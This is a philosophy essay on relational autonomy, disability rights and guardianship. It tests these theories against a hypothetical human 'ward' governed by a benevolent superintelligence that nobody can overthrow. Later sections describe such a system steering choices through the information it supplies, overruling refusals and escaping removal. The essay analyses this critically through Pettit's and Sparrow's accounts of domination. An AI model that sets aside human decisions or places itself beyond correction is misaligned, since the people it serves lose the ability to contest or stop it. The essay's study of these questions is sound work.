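Because of cases like Hill's housewife, many feminists doubt that reflecting well is enough for autonomy. Benson argues that a person can reason well and still lack the sense that she is fit to answer for what she does. He imagines an excitable, passionate woman prone to emotional outbursts in public. Her husband, a physician she trusts, treats her as unstable, and respectable medical opinion agrees with him. She does not resist, because the reasons come from a science she respects, and she gradually stops regarding herself as competent. She can still reason as well as before, but Benson holds that she has lost her autonomy.

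The husband in this story is wrong about his wife, but a superintelligence would be right if it told the ward that it could judge almost everything better than she can. Carolyn McLeod argues that autonomy requires justified self-trust, so a person can fail to meet this condition by overrating or underrating her competence. Does the ward then lose her autonomy by being accurately modest about her own judgment?

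On Benson's theory, dependence need not deprive the ward of autonomy. He requires her to regard herself as competent to answer for her conduct, and she can do that even if someone else has better judgment. A patient may know that the surgeon understands her heart far better than she does and still think that she herself must answer for agreeing to the operation. The danger is that after forty years with a carer that is nearly always right, the ward no longer notices the difference between knowing best and being answerable for the choice. Much would depend on whether the superintelligence asked for her decision or merely told her its own.

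Andrea Westlund bases autonomy on how a person responds to others rather than how she feels about herself. On her view, an autonomous person is disposed to hold herself answerable to outside critical perspectives for the commitments that guide her actions. Westlund describes two fundamentalist women who accept a subordinate place, only one of whom will respond to a critic's challenge. She counts only that woman as autonomous, even if the critic doesn't persuade her. Hill's housewife almost certainly fails this test, since any justification she gave would consist of her husband's reasons.

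The ward may do better than the housewife here. If all she can say for her life is that the superintelligence decided it, she fails. But she might say that she has thought about it, that hospitals and schools work better than they did under human management, and that she cares more about her children's health than about who is in charge. That is her own answer, whether or not it is a good one. Unlike the housewife, who has largely given up forming views, the ward may have plenty and argue for them regularly, without being able to influence what is decided.

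Westlund has given this more weight in later work. *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority* concerns normative powers, the powers to change what others may do by acts such as consenting, refusing or promising. She argues that a person has these powers only if others recognise her as having an equal basic authority to use them, and that her autonomy suffers when others do not recognise her use of them. The ward's neighbours can recognise her refusals. The superintelligence might also honour her refusal of a medicine, but if she refuses to be governed by it, it will go on governing her.

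Another worry is that answerability is too easy to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who embrace norms that oppress them often defend those norms with great confidence. An articulate ward raised by an excellent teacher would likewise have an answer to any challenge.

### Oshana: autonomy as actual control

Oshana disagrees with all of these theorists. She thinks an autonomous person has actual power and authority over the choices that matter to the direction of her life, and that no state of mind can make up for lacking them. Medieval serfs lived under the protection of a lord who controlled the general and routine aspects of their lives. They may have approved of the system, but they were not autonomous.

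Oshana's best-known example is a woman living under the Taliban who has accepted her situation out of religious piety. She is not allowed to earn her own living. She has no legal custody of her children and no say in their schooling, and she needs a male relative's company and permission to travel. Oshana says that she can follow whatever plan of life she has only because someone else wills it.

Oshana thinks the housewife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient." She also describes a newly released prisoner who would rather go back to prison. In her view he is autonomous, whatever he wants, as long as he is mentally competent and actually free. Some other philosophers do object to the woman's values. Hill thought that his housewife failed to respect herself as a moral equal, and Susan Babbitt thinks her preferences conflict with her real interests.

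The ward fails Oshana's test. The comparison with serfdom is imperfect, because a tactful superintelligence might leave her far more say over her daily life than any lord left a serf. But like the Taliban woman, she can follow her plan of life only because someone else permits it, and she cannot leave. On Khader's reading, Oshana requires freedom from domination, as do republicans such as Pettit.

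The verdict has critics. Christman objects that Oshana builds a political ideal into the definition of personal autonomy, since on her view only an egalitarian society is compatible with it. Others think it disrespectful to tell a competent woman that the life she endorses is not her own. *Dialogical Answerability and Autonomy Ascription* (2022) uses Westlund's theory to address this sort of clash between a person's experience of her own autonomy and an outsider's judgement of it.

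Oshana accepts that her account is in a sense "perfectionist", meaning it includes some view of what a good life requires. She also holds that other values can sometimes outweigh our commitment to autonomy. Her verdict on the ward therefore does not settle whether the ward would be better off with more control and worse care.

The dispute over Hill's housewife is easier to follow if we separate her choice of life from the life itself. Walsh quotes Garnett's suggestion that a deferential wife may have chosen her life autonomously and yet live a life that is less "self-authored" than "ghost-written". A proceduralist has good grounds for saying that she chose autonomously, and Oshana has good grounds for saying that the life she leads is ghost-written. Similarly, even if the ward chose her life with great care, she would still have no control over what came after that choice.

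### Mackenzie's three dimensions, and the verdicts

Catriona Mackenzie proposes that these theorists have been describing different parts of one thing. She divides autonomy into three dimensions:

- Self-determination is having the opportunities one needs to make and carry out decisions of practical importance to one's life. Oshana's theory is about this.
- Self-governance is having the skills and capacities to make such decisions. Friedman and Meyers describe it.
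- Self-authorization is regarding oneself as having the authority to decide. Benson and Westlund are mostly concerned with this, and Mackenzie thinks that people can sustain it only where others recognise them.

The table applies each account to the housewife and the ward. The verdicts on the ward assume that the superintelligence leaves her free to think and to run her daily life, since otherwise she would lack autonomy on nearly every account.

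| Account | Hill's deferential housewife | Satisfied ward | Reason for the verdict on the ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman (procedural) | Can be autonomous, to a lesser degree | Yes, above the threshold | She endorses her life on reflection, and nothing stops her from living by her values so far |
| Christman (procedural) | Autonomous if she would not reject her wants on learning their history | Yes, on the same condition | Her contentment is hers if she would keep it after learning where it came from |
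| Meyers (procedural, based on skills) | Doubtful, because she hardly defines aims of her own | Uncertain | She may decide daily matters well but have little practice in imagining another way to live |
| Benson (self-worth) | No, if she does not think herself fit to direct her conduct | Uncertain | She must still regard herself as answerable beside a carer that outdoes her |
| Westlund (answerability) | Almost certainly not | Yes, with a reservation | She can defend her life in her own terms, but her refusal of the whole arrangement has no effect |
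| Oshana (socio-relational) | No | No | The superintelligence holds effective control, and she cannot leave |
| Mackenzie (three dimensions) | Weak in self-authorization, perhaps in the others | No self-determination over the arrangement; the other two possible | She may have the skills and the self-respect, but lacks the opportunity to change her position |

Relational theories of autonomy differ on whether the satisfied ward can be autonomous. Friedman, Christman and Meyers all accept that selves are thoroughly social, and on their theories she can be. Westlund classes her own theory as constitutively relational, but it requires only a readiness to answer others. Oshana makes autonomy depend on who has control, and only this condition rules the ward out regardless of what she thinks or says.

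None of the theories in the table accounts well for the woman with severe cognitive disabilities, because each requires some ability to reflect, and Oshana's also requires mental competence. This does not diminish the woman's dignity if Kittay is right, but it does mean that the concept of autonomy cannot cover everything we owe to people in care.

Mackenzie's scheme seems the best of these for describing the ward, because a single yes or no would hide what is odd about her. But it leaves open how the dimensions combine. Nobody has established whether a person who does well on two and badly on the third is autonomous overall, or even whether that question makes sense.

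### Khader's objection

Serene Khader, a philosopher at the City University of New York, thinks that feminists should drop constitutive theories like Oshana's because of how people will use them. We normally object to paternalism, the overriding of a person's choice for her own good, because it violates her autonomy. But if autonomy consists partly in decent social conditions, she argues, oppressed people have less of it by definition, so the objection protects them less than it protects their oppressors.

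If having more options is part of being autonomous, then forcing options on someone can make her more autonomous, and coercion may even seem to benefit her. Khader cites Uma Narayan's observation that people who want coercive measures against practices such as veiling often argue that the choices of women with few options deserve less respect. Oshana herself accepts that strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes necessary to protect a competent person's autonomy from her own conduct.

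Khader's main example is Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour. She straightens her hair, buys expensive clothes and stays agreeable because colleagues and clients would otherwise think her hostile or less competent. Suppose she has come to enjoy all this. A reform that ended these practices might widen women's options in the long run, but it would take away something she cares about. Someone using a constitutive theory could easily count the new options as a gain in Lydia's autonomy and overlook the loss.

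Natalie Stoljar, who defends these theories, says that women need the freedom to do otherwise than oppressive norms demand, but that this is no reason to force them to use it. Khader replies that some opportunities are best secured by force, as compulsory vaccination best secures the chance to avoid rubella. Mackenzie, another defender, says that people's claim against coercion rests on their rationality, not their autonomy. Khader wonders what is gained, in that case, by counting opportunities as part of autonomy when we already have the word "opportunity".

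For wards of a superintelligence, the problem becomes circular. On Oshana's account, the superintelligence's power over the ward deprives her of autonomy. If people without autonomy have a weaker claim against being overruled, the existence of that power would help to justify its use. Since every human would be in the same position, only the superintelligence would be fully protected against paternalism.

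The theory could also be misused in the opposite direction, by a movement to free humanity or a superintelligence with scruples that decides to end the care of people who are begging for it to continue. Those people would resemble Oshana's prisoner, who is released against his wishes and is autonomous all the same. Khader's point about Lydia applies to them with some force, because they would lose a life they valued while their liberators counted the change as an improvement.

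Only part of Khader's case against paternalism applies to a superintelligence. She argues that outsiders are bad at predicting what will help oppressed people, who know things about their own lives that the powerful miss, but a superintelligence might miss very little. Her other main objection, that paternalism puts people further under the will of those who already dominate them, applies to a superintelligence at least as well as to any government.

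The objection is a good one because it shows that "she lacks autonomy" is a dangerous way to report that somebody else controls the ward's life. Listeners will take it to mean that she cannot decide for herself. But the objection does not show that Oshana is mistaken about the ward. The adult under kindly guardianship has reason to care about the difference, since her guardian's power over her is no evidence that she lacks judgement. Khader would reserve "autonomy" for the capacity to reflect and choose, and say that people in bad conditions lack opportunities. If we follow her, the ward may be autonomous and still have a serious complaint about her position. The procedural verdict then protects her choices from interference without implying that the superintelligence's power over her is acceptable.

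### Counting machines among our relationships

These theorists all had human relationships in mind. *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy* (Kempt, Colombo and Nagel, 2024) proposes that machines can also belong to the network of relationships that supports a person's autonomy. Its most persuasive example is a young pregnant woman in a very conservative community who is inclined to have an abortion and cannot talk to her family or most of her friends about it. A chatbot that helps her think through what she wants, plan her finances and find out about clinics may support her autonomy where the people around her do not.

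They use decision theory to separate support from interference. A decision consists of the available actions, the ways the world might turn out, and the value the person places on each combination. In their example, a woman choosing health insurance for the next ten years thinks she has a 20 per cent chance of falling ill.

| | Falls ill (20%) | Stays well (80%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
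| Premium insurance | 6 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Basic insurance | 4 | 5 | 4.8 |
| No insurance | 0 | 10 | 8.0 |

The expected value weights each outcome by its probability, so for premium insurance it is 6 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.6. Going without insurance has the highest expected value. But people tend to undervalue future benefits and misjudge small risks, so her figures may not reflect what she really believes and wants. A friend, a doctor or a machine can help her correct them. Kempt and colleagues count this as support if the machine helps her build and fill in the table, but not if it takes away options she had before or changes the payoffs with rewards and penalties.

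Their test is useful, but a machine can steer her considerably without failing it outright. With the values in the table, she should switch to premium insurance as soon as she puts her chance of falling ill above 7 in 13, or about 54 per cent. Whoever supplies that probability can therefore reverse her decision without changing any option or payoff. A figure given honestly would still be support, because it would help her decision better express her values and beliefs. But the ward would have to trust that it was given honestly.

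Kempt and colleagues do not want machines to replace human relationships. They say that current systems match a user to a profile without appreciating her as a person. They also say that we cannot blame a machine for its mistakes or properly call it trustworthy, because it has no real agency or interests. A superintelligence might understand the ward better than her friends do. Blaming it would be possible in principle, but would achieve little if nobody could make it change course.

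The test is harder to apply to the set of available actions. The ward can neither leave the superintelligence nor overrule it. If she once had these options and it took them away, it interfered with her autonomy by this test, however well it advised her on everything else. But a ward born a century later never had them, so nobody took them from her. To apply the test to her, we would need another baseline, such as the options she would have if people still ran their own affairs. Choosing that baseline means deciding how much control a person ought to have over her life, which is the question on which Oshana and the proceduralists disagree.

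## Why disability thinkers accept dependence and reject guardianship

The disabled activists who began organising in the United States in the late 1960s had a practical reason to ask how much control people should have over their own lives. Many could not get out of bed without help, and they wanted to decide when they got up. They came to believe that needing help is nothing to be ashamed of, and that it does not give anyone else the right to make decisions for the person who needs it.

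### Independence as control over one's help

In *Dipendenza*, the Italian version of her essay on dependency, Kittay (2016) traces the independent living movement to Berkeley, Denver, Seattle and Urbana-Champaign. Its founders, fairly young people with physical disabilities, demanded accessible transport, housing, schools and jobs so that they could control their circumstances about as well as people without physical disabilities.

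Rehabilitation experts generally measured independence by what a disabled person could do alone. By that measure, a man who cannot dress himself lacks independence until somebody teaches him how. Judy Heumann, one of the movement's founders, instead defined independence as being able to make independent decisions. It "does not mean doing things physically alone," she wrote. Kittay describes this as a shift from independence as self-sufficiency to independence as self-determination.

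Irving Zola, a sociologist and disability activist, had taken pride in getting to places without help. He later decided that he had given up a lot to do so and had undermined his own social and psychological independence. He found that he wanted the quality of life he could have with help.

Suppose a man needs two hours to dress himself and is then too tired to work. With an assistant he directs, he dresses in twenty minutes and goes to the office. He needs another person more than he would if he dressed alone, but by Heumann's definition he is more independent because he decides how to spend his morning.

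Now suppose that an agency chooses the assistant and sends her at half past nine because that suits its rota. She gives him the same help, perhaps more skilfully. His need has not changed, but he has lost his job. Activists objected to this kind of control, not to the help.

His control has limits even in the good version. The right to dismiss his assistant gives him little control unless somebody pays the wages and there are other assistants to hire. If she fails to turn up, he stays in bed. Kittay makes a related point about the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, which she thinks treats care much as the rest of us treat farming. We depend on farmers, but we rarely meet them, and we pay a middleman for the food. A carer, by contrast, is in the room and directly controls the small details of someone's life, while middlemen decide whether she comes and what kind of care she gives. The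 activists therefore had a good reason for wanting to cut out the middlemen.

The British disability scholar Michael Oliver went further than Heumann. He argued that economic, political and social forces create disabled people's dependency, rather than their impairments. He was right about much of this. If a man who uses a wheelchair lives at the top of a flight of steps and depends on his brother to leave the house, a lift would end that dependence. But Oliver's argument does not cover Kittay's daughter Sesha, whose dependence is inevitable.

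### Kittay's charge against the movement

Kittay admires what the movement achieved, but she thinks it kept the myth of independence. In her view, independence is an ideal that nobody meets and that had long served to exclude disabled people, and the movement redefined it so that some of them could qualify.

In 1987 the British Council of Organisations of Disabled People attacked the idea that disabled people need to be "looked after", which it said turned them into passive recipients of professional services. Kittay replies that some people do need looking after, because some impairments affect the capacity for self-determination, just as others affect walking or sight. If disabled people escape contempt by making their own decisions, people like Sesha, who can make few, are still exposed to it and have fewer allies than before.

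Kittay also worries about the assistant's dignity. Somebody still has to do the washing, dressing and toileting, and Kittay borrows the philosopher Annette Baier's phrase "moral proletariat" for such workers. Most employees carry out other people's decisions, and decent pay, fixed hours and the freedom to quit protect them. But the man who directs an assistant has an interest in her being overlooked, because his claim to be independent is more convincing when nobody notices her.

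For this man, the dispute is partly about words. Kittay says that what Zola called independence is better called "managed dependence", and the two of them would arrange his day in much the same way. She also accepts the movement's main demand, that everyone should have as much control over their life as possible. The disagreement is substantive in Sesha's case. Kittay is right that Sesha is owed more than control over her help, since she can exercise so little of it.

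The word "care" deepens the disagreement. *Politico-Epistemic Tensions Regarding Personal Assistance and Care for People with Disabilities*, a literature review, reports that disabled people associate care with oppression and devaluation, while feminist theorists see it as a way to gain visibility and political commitment. The review also repeats a warning that the debate draws mostly on a few countries, such as Britain, the United States and Norway.

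Kittay discussed care and respect with the bioethicists Kevin Mintz and David Wasserman in the *Hastings Center Report*. Mintz and Wasserman's "Caring for People with Disabilities: An Ethics of Respect" (2020) reviewed her book *Learning from My Daughter*. They expected the book to make a major contribution and to cause controversy among disability scholars. Kittay wrote a response.

Care and respect can conflict when a person wants something that is bad for her. Kittay argued in 2011 that if autonomy is the norm for all human dealings, paternalism is the only option left for people who fall short of it. She thinks cooperative, respectful and attentive relations are better than paternalism. This answer works well for Sesha, whose carers have to work out what she wants from where she is looking, but less well for the man with the assistant. If he wants to go out in January without a coat,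 the assistant can be attentive and warn him that he will freeze, but one of them has to make the final decision. Attentiveness does not determine which of them decides, while under the movement's rule the decision is his.

### From interdependence to control over the terms

Some later disability thinkers have tried to move past the conflict between independence and care by stressing interdependence. Even a woman who seems to travel independently in a power wheelchair relies on paved roads, electricity and people who repair wheelchairs. Everyone else who travels also relies on roads and electricity. In 2018 Cynthia Bennett and colleagues applied this idea to the design of assistive technology. They asked designers to notice how disabled people and those around them both give and receive help, and to value what disabled people contribute.

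Kittay cautions that people must acknowledge their dependence before they can acknowledge their interdependence, and that sometimes a person is dependent and cannot give anything back. The satisfied ward is in this position, because the superintelligence needs nothing from her. If dependence were acceptable only when people gave something in return, the ward's dependence would be unacceptable.

Another weakness of interdependence is that people can impose it on one another. Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026) set out to address this in *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*. They found the problem in research on technology and the social lives of disabled people. A keyword search of computing conferences and journals from January 2011 to June 2025 returned 8,731 results, and filtering by social terms reduced these to 1,599. Jang screened the titles and abstracts, narrowed the set to 605 papers, and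 chose 90 that examined people's experience in depth and engaged with theory.

Jang then read the 90 papers and extracted 362 concepts, keeping the original wording where possible. The team grouped these into 46 codes and then into six themes, such as how people disclose a disability and who does the work of making things accessible. Across all six themes, disabled people wanted more control as individuals but also more support from others, often in the same situation. To interpret this tension, Jang and colleagues compared the material with a psychological theory of motivation, a sociological theory of how people negotiate meanings, and work by disabled scholars and others on bodies and technology.

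They concluded that researchers had been treating two questions as one: whether someone acts alone or with help, and who sets the terms. Their matrix separates the two, and the examples here come from the papers they reviewed.

| | Others set the terms | The person's own terms are upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | People who do not speak in social virtual reality are isolated because the platforms favour speech | People with chronic illness can withdraw to rest without losing later support |
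| Acting with others | Families wait months for an insurer to approve a child's device | People who stutter design meeting tools that hold their turn and slow down fluent speakers |

Jang and colleagues call the right-hand column "relational sovereignty". It requires both that a person has a choice and that other people and the surrounding institutions uphold it. A chance to speak in a meeting is not enough for someone who stutters if colleagues finish his sentences. Jang and colleagues call the left-hand column "dependence", which means that others dictate the terms and the person can neither negotiate nor refuse them.

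The evidence for this is interpretive. Jang picked papers partly because they discussed independence and interdependence, so he was bound to find tension between the two. The papers are in English and come mostly from richer countries. The study also does not count how many disabled people would choose control over better help if they could have only one. Still, it gives good reason to think the two questions are distinct, since the same kind of help appears in both columns.

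Jang and colleagues make dependence bad by definition, so the man who directs his assistant does not count as dependent, although he still cannot get out of bed without her. Kittay could fairly object that this again hides his need. It is clearer to use "dependence" for the need and to say that Jang and colleagues object to being under another's power.

The satisfied ward belongs in the lower left of the matrix, however pleasant her life is, because she cannot negotiate or refuse the arrangement itself. She still couldn't if the superintelligence decided that she ought to be more independent and withdrew. One paper in the corpus describes smartwatches that were meant to make children more autonomous but reduced their parents' involvement even when the children preferred to do things together. A superintelligence that forced independence on people for their own good would only move the ward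 from the bottom of the left-hand column to the top.

### Article 12 and the end of guardianship

The United Nations wrote the demand for control over one's help into international law in 2006, when it adopted the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. Under Article 12, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life. Legal capacity means having rights and being able to use them, for instance by signing a lease or refusing an operation. The article also obliges states to give people the support they need to exercise their legal capacity.

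Critics had already attacked guardianship for treating competence as all or nothing. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people*, an older article whose title uses the language of its day, argued for limited guardianship, under which a person loses only the powers she cannot exercise safely. The UN committee that oversees the convention rejected even limited guardianship. In General Comment No. 1, its 2014 interpretation of Article 12, it told states to replace substituted decision-making with supported decision-making.

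In substituted decision-making, a court or other body takes away a person's legal capacity, sometimes for only a single decision. Someone else, whom she may not have chosen, then decides based on what they believe is objectively best for her. In supported decision-making, she gets help to understand, choose and communicate, but keeps the legal power to decide.

Suppose the adult under kindly guardianship wants to leave her group home and rent a flat with her boyfriend. Her guardian listens carefully, worries about the boyfriend and the rent, and says no. Under the committee's scheme, a supporter she trusts would explain the lease in plain words, visit the flat with her and help her work out how much money she would have left after rent. The supporter could say that the boyfriend was a bad idea, but the woman would decide whether to sign, and the landlord would have to accept her signature.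 The committee holds that she has the same right as other tenants to take risks and make mistakes.

Support can steer a person as well as help her. *Care and choice architecture* looks at how relatives support adults with intellectual disabilities in everyday decisions. It combines Kittay's ethics with the theory of choice architecture, which concerns how the way options are presented affects what people choose. It argues that people with intellectual disabilities often need relatives to structure a choice suitably, taking their wishes into account. For example, a mother who knows that forty breakfast cereals will upset her son offers him two. He makes a real choice, but only after she has ruled out the other thirty-eight. If the supporter were a superintelligence, the ward might find every choice clear and manageable without knowing which options the system had left out.

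The committee also rejected the usual practice of testing how well people make decisions to determine who may keep legal capacity. It objected that such tests are applied mainly to disabled people, and that they rest on the assumption that an assessor can accurately judge the inner workings of someone else's mind. This is the most radical part of the General Comment, and most legal systems have not accepted it. *The Separate Grounds of Competence* (Bromwich and Millum, 2026) describes the test widely accepted in the United States. A patient may consent to treatment only if she can communicate a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate what it means for her and reason about her options.

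Reform has been uneven. Peru in 2018 and Colombia in 2019 largely abolished guardianship for disabled adults. Spain followed in 2021 but allows a court to appoint a representative in exceptional cases. Ireland ended new wardships in April 2023 and gave its courts until April 2026 to review existing ones. Like Spain, it kept court-appointed representatives, for people who cannot decide even with support. Many American states now recognise supported decision-making agreements but also keep guardianship, a combination the committee considers inadequate. In England and Wales, others still decide for people who lack capacity, based on the person's best interests. Bromwich and Millum (2026) take it as normal that someone else makes medical and financial decisions for most people with severe cognitive disabilities.

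### When a person cannot express a choice

The committee's scheme seems to fail for people like Sesha. Nobody can support her in deciding whether to have heart surgery, because she cannot understand the question. Someone else will decide, and calling that decision hers seems polite but untrue.

The committee replies that if real efforts to learn what a person wants have failed, others must act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of her best interests. Suppose Sesha has to move to either a home with an excellent medical wing or one with a swimming pool and a piano. A decision based on her best interests might well favor the medical wing. Someone interpreting her will would instead begin with what people have seen of her over the years, and since she loves music and water, the pool and the piano would count for a great deal.

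The reply works for choices like this one, where a person's life contains evidence about what she would want, but it works badly for heart surgery, because nothing in Sesha's behaviour indicates a view on surgical risk. The interpreter then has to rely on some idea of what is good for her, and a best interpretation becomes hard to tell from a best-interests decision. Kittay has already rejected as presumptuous the idea that a carer can speak as Sesha's second self. It may be more honest to admit that somebody else is deciding, to require evidence about Sesha wherever it exists, and to let others challenge the decision.

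Bromwich and Millum discuss people whose competence is harder to judge, such as Donna Rayhons, who had severe dementia and lived in a nursing home in Iowa. Her husband Henry said that she enjoyed sex with him and sometimes asked for it. The home's doctor found that she could no longer consent, and prosecutors charged Henry with sexual abuse, but the court acquitted him. On the usual view of competence, Donna either could decide or could not.

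They argue instead that competence consists of two rights. One is the power to change what others may do to you, as when consent turns an assault into an embrace. This power requires only the capacity to value things, which many people with moderate dementia still have. The other is a claim against people interfering with your decisions for your own good. It requires the capacity to be responsible for your actions, which is much more demanding. If Donna could still value things, she could consent to sex with Henry, but if she could no longer be responsible for her actions, her carers had a duty to consider whether it was good for her overall.

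The committee would not accept this approach, since it lets carers overrule Donna because of her disability. But the approach treats her better than guardianship does, because her yes and no still count even when someone has to protect her.

The satisfied ward can say what she wants, so no one needs a best interpretation of her will. This makes the arrangement harder to defend. Sesha's carers decide for her because they have no other way to proceed, but a superintelligence could ask the ward. It could object, perhaps correctly, that its interpretation of her deepest wishes was more accurate than her answer. The General Comment, however, allows interpretation only when a person's will cannot be discovered by other means, so even a more accurate interpretation could not replace her answer.

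### Wikler's puzzle

In *Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded* (1979), the American philosopher of medicine Daniel Wikler raised a problem for those who disagree with the committee and believe that people with too little ability may properly have guardians. A person of ordinary intelligence may think he is entitled to manage the affairs of someone with a mild intellectual disability because he would do it better. But a gifted person would manage the ordinary person's affairs better too, so by the same reasoning the gifted could be guardians of everyone else.

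Hardly anyone accepts this conclusion. Wikler avoided it by arguing that competence is a threshold, not a ranking. Managing wages or signing an ordinary contract takes a certain amount of intelligence, and anyone who has enough is competent, however many people are more intelligent. A mathematician and a postman are equally entitled to sign a lease, but someone who cannot understand what a lease is may need a guardian.

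Wikler also saw the difficulty. How much intelligence is enough depends on how hard the tasks are, and society largely decides that. In a later chapter on cognitive enhancement, which *Future Incompetence* (Hanson, 2009) quotes at length, he writes that people with mild intellectual disabilities often do not seem dull while they live on certain farms, but do as soon as they move to the city. Their minds have not changed, but the majority has arranged the city to suit itself, and people who cannot manage there lose rights for their own protection.

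He then imagines that some people enhance their intelligence and others do not, and asks whether the enhanced would be entitled to take away everyone else's rights, presumably for humanitarian reasons. "In a word: yes", he answers. Hanson tests paternalists by asking whether, if their superior minds entitle them to rule the lives of others, they would accept the rule of future people with much better minds than theirs.

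### Whether the threshold protects humanity

On the threshold view, a superintelligence could not use the simplest argument for ruling people, that it is far cleverer than they are. Its intelligence does not make a person any less able to choose a doctor, raise a child or run a shop. This protection would cover much of an ordinary life.

People stay above the threshold of competence only as long as the tasks they face stay the same. If a superintelligence redesigned medicine, money and law in ways no human could follow, people would fall below the threshold without losing any ability. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* describes how this could happen without anyone declaring people incompetent. We already run democratic institutions that some cognitively disabled adults cannot understand, and most of us think we are entitled to do so. "Superenhanced" beings might feel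 just as entitled to introduce political arrangements too sophisticated for us. People could then keep all their current legal rights but be unable to use the important ones.

Wikler defends the majority on the ground that nobody has a natural right that would rule out every arrangement unfavourable to the less talented. This defence has some force because the majority would lose a great deal in a society simple enough for everyone. It is weaker for a benevolent superintelligence that needs nothing from people, which would have much less to lose. If it could easily keep human affairs within human understanding and chose not to, it could hardly give people's confusion as its reason for taking charge. The defence is stronger if people themselves would lose by the simpler arrangement. For example, few patients would refuse a cure for cancer just because neither they nor their doctors might understand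 it.

One could set a threshold for competence that does not change with the tasks. *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) argues against Wikler that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good, but does not let enhanced people do the same to people of normal ability. Most of us want this conclusion, but to defend it, one has to say what normal people have that makes them competent in any surroundings.

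Bromwich and Millum's two capacities are promising candidates. A complicated economy cannot stop the ward from valuing things, so on their account she would keep the power to give or withhold consent. Her claim against paternalism is less secure. They describe Medhi, a man with moderate dementia and leukaemia. He has given blood for years, understands what that involves, and should be able to keep deciding about it. But he cannot grasp the purpose of an experimental drug trial and remains convinced that it will cure him, so it seems right for someone else to decide whether he joins. Beside a superintelligence, a healthy adult might be in Medhi's position on large questions. She could decide well about her own work and family, yet misunderstand a choice between two ways of running the world's food supply every time someone explained it.

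Other philosophers doubt that there is a threshold at all. In *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, den Hartogh (2015) points out that in practice people demand more ability when more is at risk. Doctors who consider a patient competent to accept a safe treatment may be harder to persuade of her competence when she refuses the only thing that will save her life. He thinks we should admit that we are weighing the harm she would suffer, how much the decision matters by her own values, what overruling her would do to her autonomy, and how well she can decide. *Epistocratic Paternalism* likewise holds that knowing better does not by itself justify taking charge, but plausibly does when one person's competence is low enough and the other would do sufficiently better.

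This is probably an accurate account of how people judge one another, but it would give the ward little protection against being overruled. A superintelligence could foresee harm in many choices that now look harmless, such as taking one job rather than another, so it would have reason to overrule her far more often. Its decisions would also improve on hers by more than any human guardian's could. Only her autonomy would count against overruling her, and the superintelligence would decide how much weight to give it.

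Article 12 protects her better than any of these answers, because under it the difficulty of a decision entitles her to more help and never removes her right to make it. A superintelligence that followed it would explain the two food systems as often as people liked, tell them which it preferred, and then carry out their decision. But people could then overrule it, and none of them would be a satisfied ward. The article also requires regular review by an independent authority, so that someone can step in when a person's helpers start making her decisions for her. A court can remove the guardian of an Irish or American ward, but nobody could remove a superintelligence that stopped listening to people.

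## The objection that even benevolent power dominates

Suppose the superintelligence never stops listening. It explains its plans, asks people what they think and nearly always does what they want. Republican philosophers would say that these people are still unfree, because only the superintelligence's own will keeps it listening.

These republicans take their name from ancient Rome and have no connection with the American party. In *Domination and Subordination*, Philip Pettit (2026), who teaches at Princeton, notes that the Romans used *dominatio* for a master's relation to a slave. They held that the slave was unfree because he depended on the master's will, even if the master gave him plenty of latitude. Pettit has spent some thirty years developing this idea into a general theory of freedom.

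### What counts as domination

The definition that Sparrow borrows comes from Pettit's work of 1997. One agent dominates another to the extent that it can

1. interfere,
2. arbitrarily,
3. in some of the choices open to the other.

Interfering means removing one of a person's options, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Suppose a woman wants to take a job in another town. Her father could hide her car keys, stop her allowance if she goes, or falsely tell her that the firm is about to collapse.

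In 1997 Pettit called interference arbitrary when nothing forces the person who interferes to track the interests of those affected, as those people judge them. Power can be arbitrary in this sense without being capricious. In later work Pettit asks whether the people affected control the interference. Suppose a tax inspector and a racketeer both take money from a shopkeeper. She can appeal against the inspector's demand and vote with others to change the tax, but she can do nothing about the racketeer's demand, even if he is fair-minded and charges less. Pettit concludes that power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can contest it more or less effectively.

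The choices that matter most are what Pettit calls the basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house, making contracts and managing one's own affairs. A choice counts as a basic liberty only if everyone can enjoy it at the same time. If an employer could sack a woman for criticising the government but lets her say what she likes, Pettit says she has latitude but not liberty, because she speaks by the employer's permission.

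His "eyeball test" for how much protection is enough is that people should be able to look one another in the eye without good reason to be fearful or deferential because of the other's power to interfere. The test concerns reasons rather than feelings, since a free person may be timid and a slave may be defiant. Protection need not be perfect, and sometimes the prospect of ostracism is enough to restrain the powerful.

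The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that this makes republicans worry about mere possibilities, which are endless. Pettit answers by distinguishing two kinds of possibility. Someone may one day gain power over you, and that should worry you only in proportion to how likely it is. But if someone already has that power, their having it is a fact about your present position, however unlikely they are to use it. A person who fears that somebody will build an uncontrollable superintelligence is worrying about a risk. The satisfied ward already lives under such a superintelligence, so her complaint remains even if the risk of harm falls to zero.

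Pettit's theory allows a machine to be a master. For him, an agent is any system that reliably pursues a goal in varied circumstances, guided by its representation of them, and a superintelligence would easily qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes small precedents in warehouse and delivery work, where algorithms set workers' workloads and penalties and the workers have no way to contest them. A republican would usually say that the owners dominate these workers through the software, but the ward's superintelligence has no owner.

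### Sparrow's answers to three replies

Sparrow's argument follows almost directly from the definition of domination. A superintelligence could interfere in human choices, and nobody could hold it accountable because it could defeat any attempt to restrain it. Its friendliness would affect how it used this power, but it would still have it. The ward fails Oshana's test of autonomy for much the same reason.

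Sparrow argues that even a friendly superintelligence that interfered only in our interests would be a benevolent dictator, because interference is compatible with our freedom only if we could resist it. One reply is that the superintelligence might ask what we want, listen to our deliberations and then carry out our decisions, as a civil service does. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he says that power must be "hostage to reason", which requires more than listening. A government has to justify itself to its citizens, and if it fails to convince them, they must be able to stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. People could petition a superintelligence, but they would have no way to overthrow it if it refused them.

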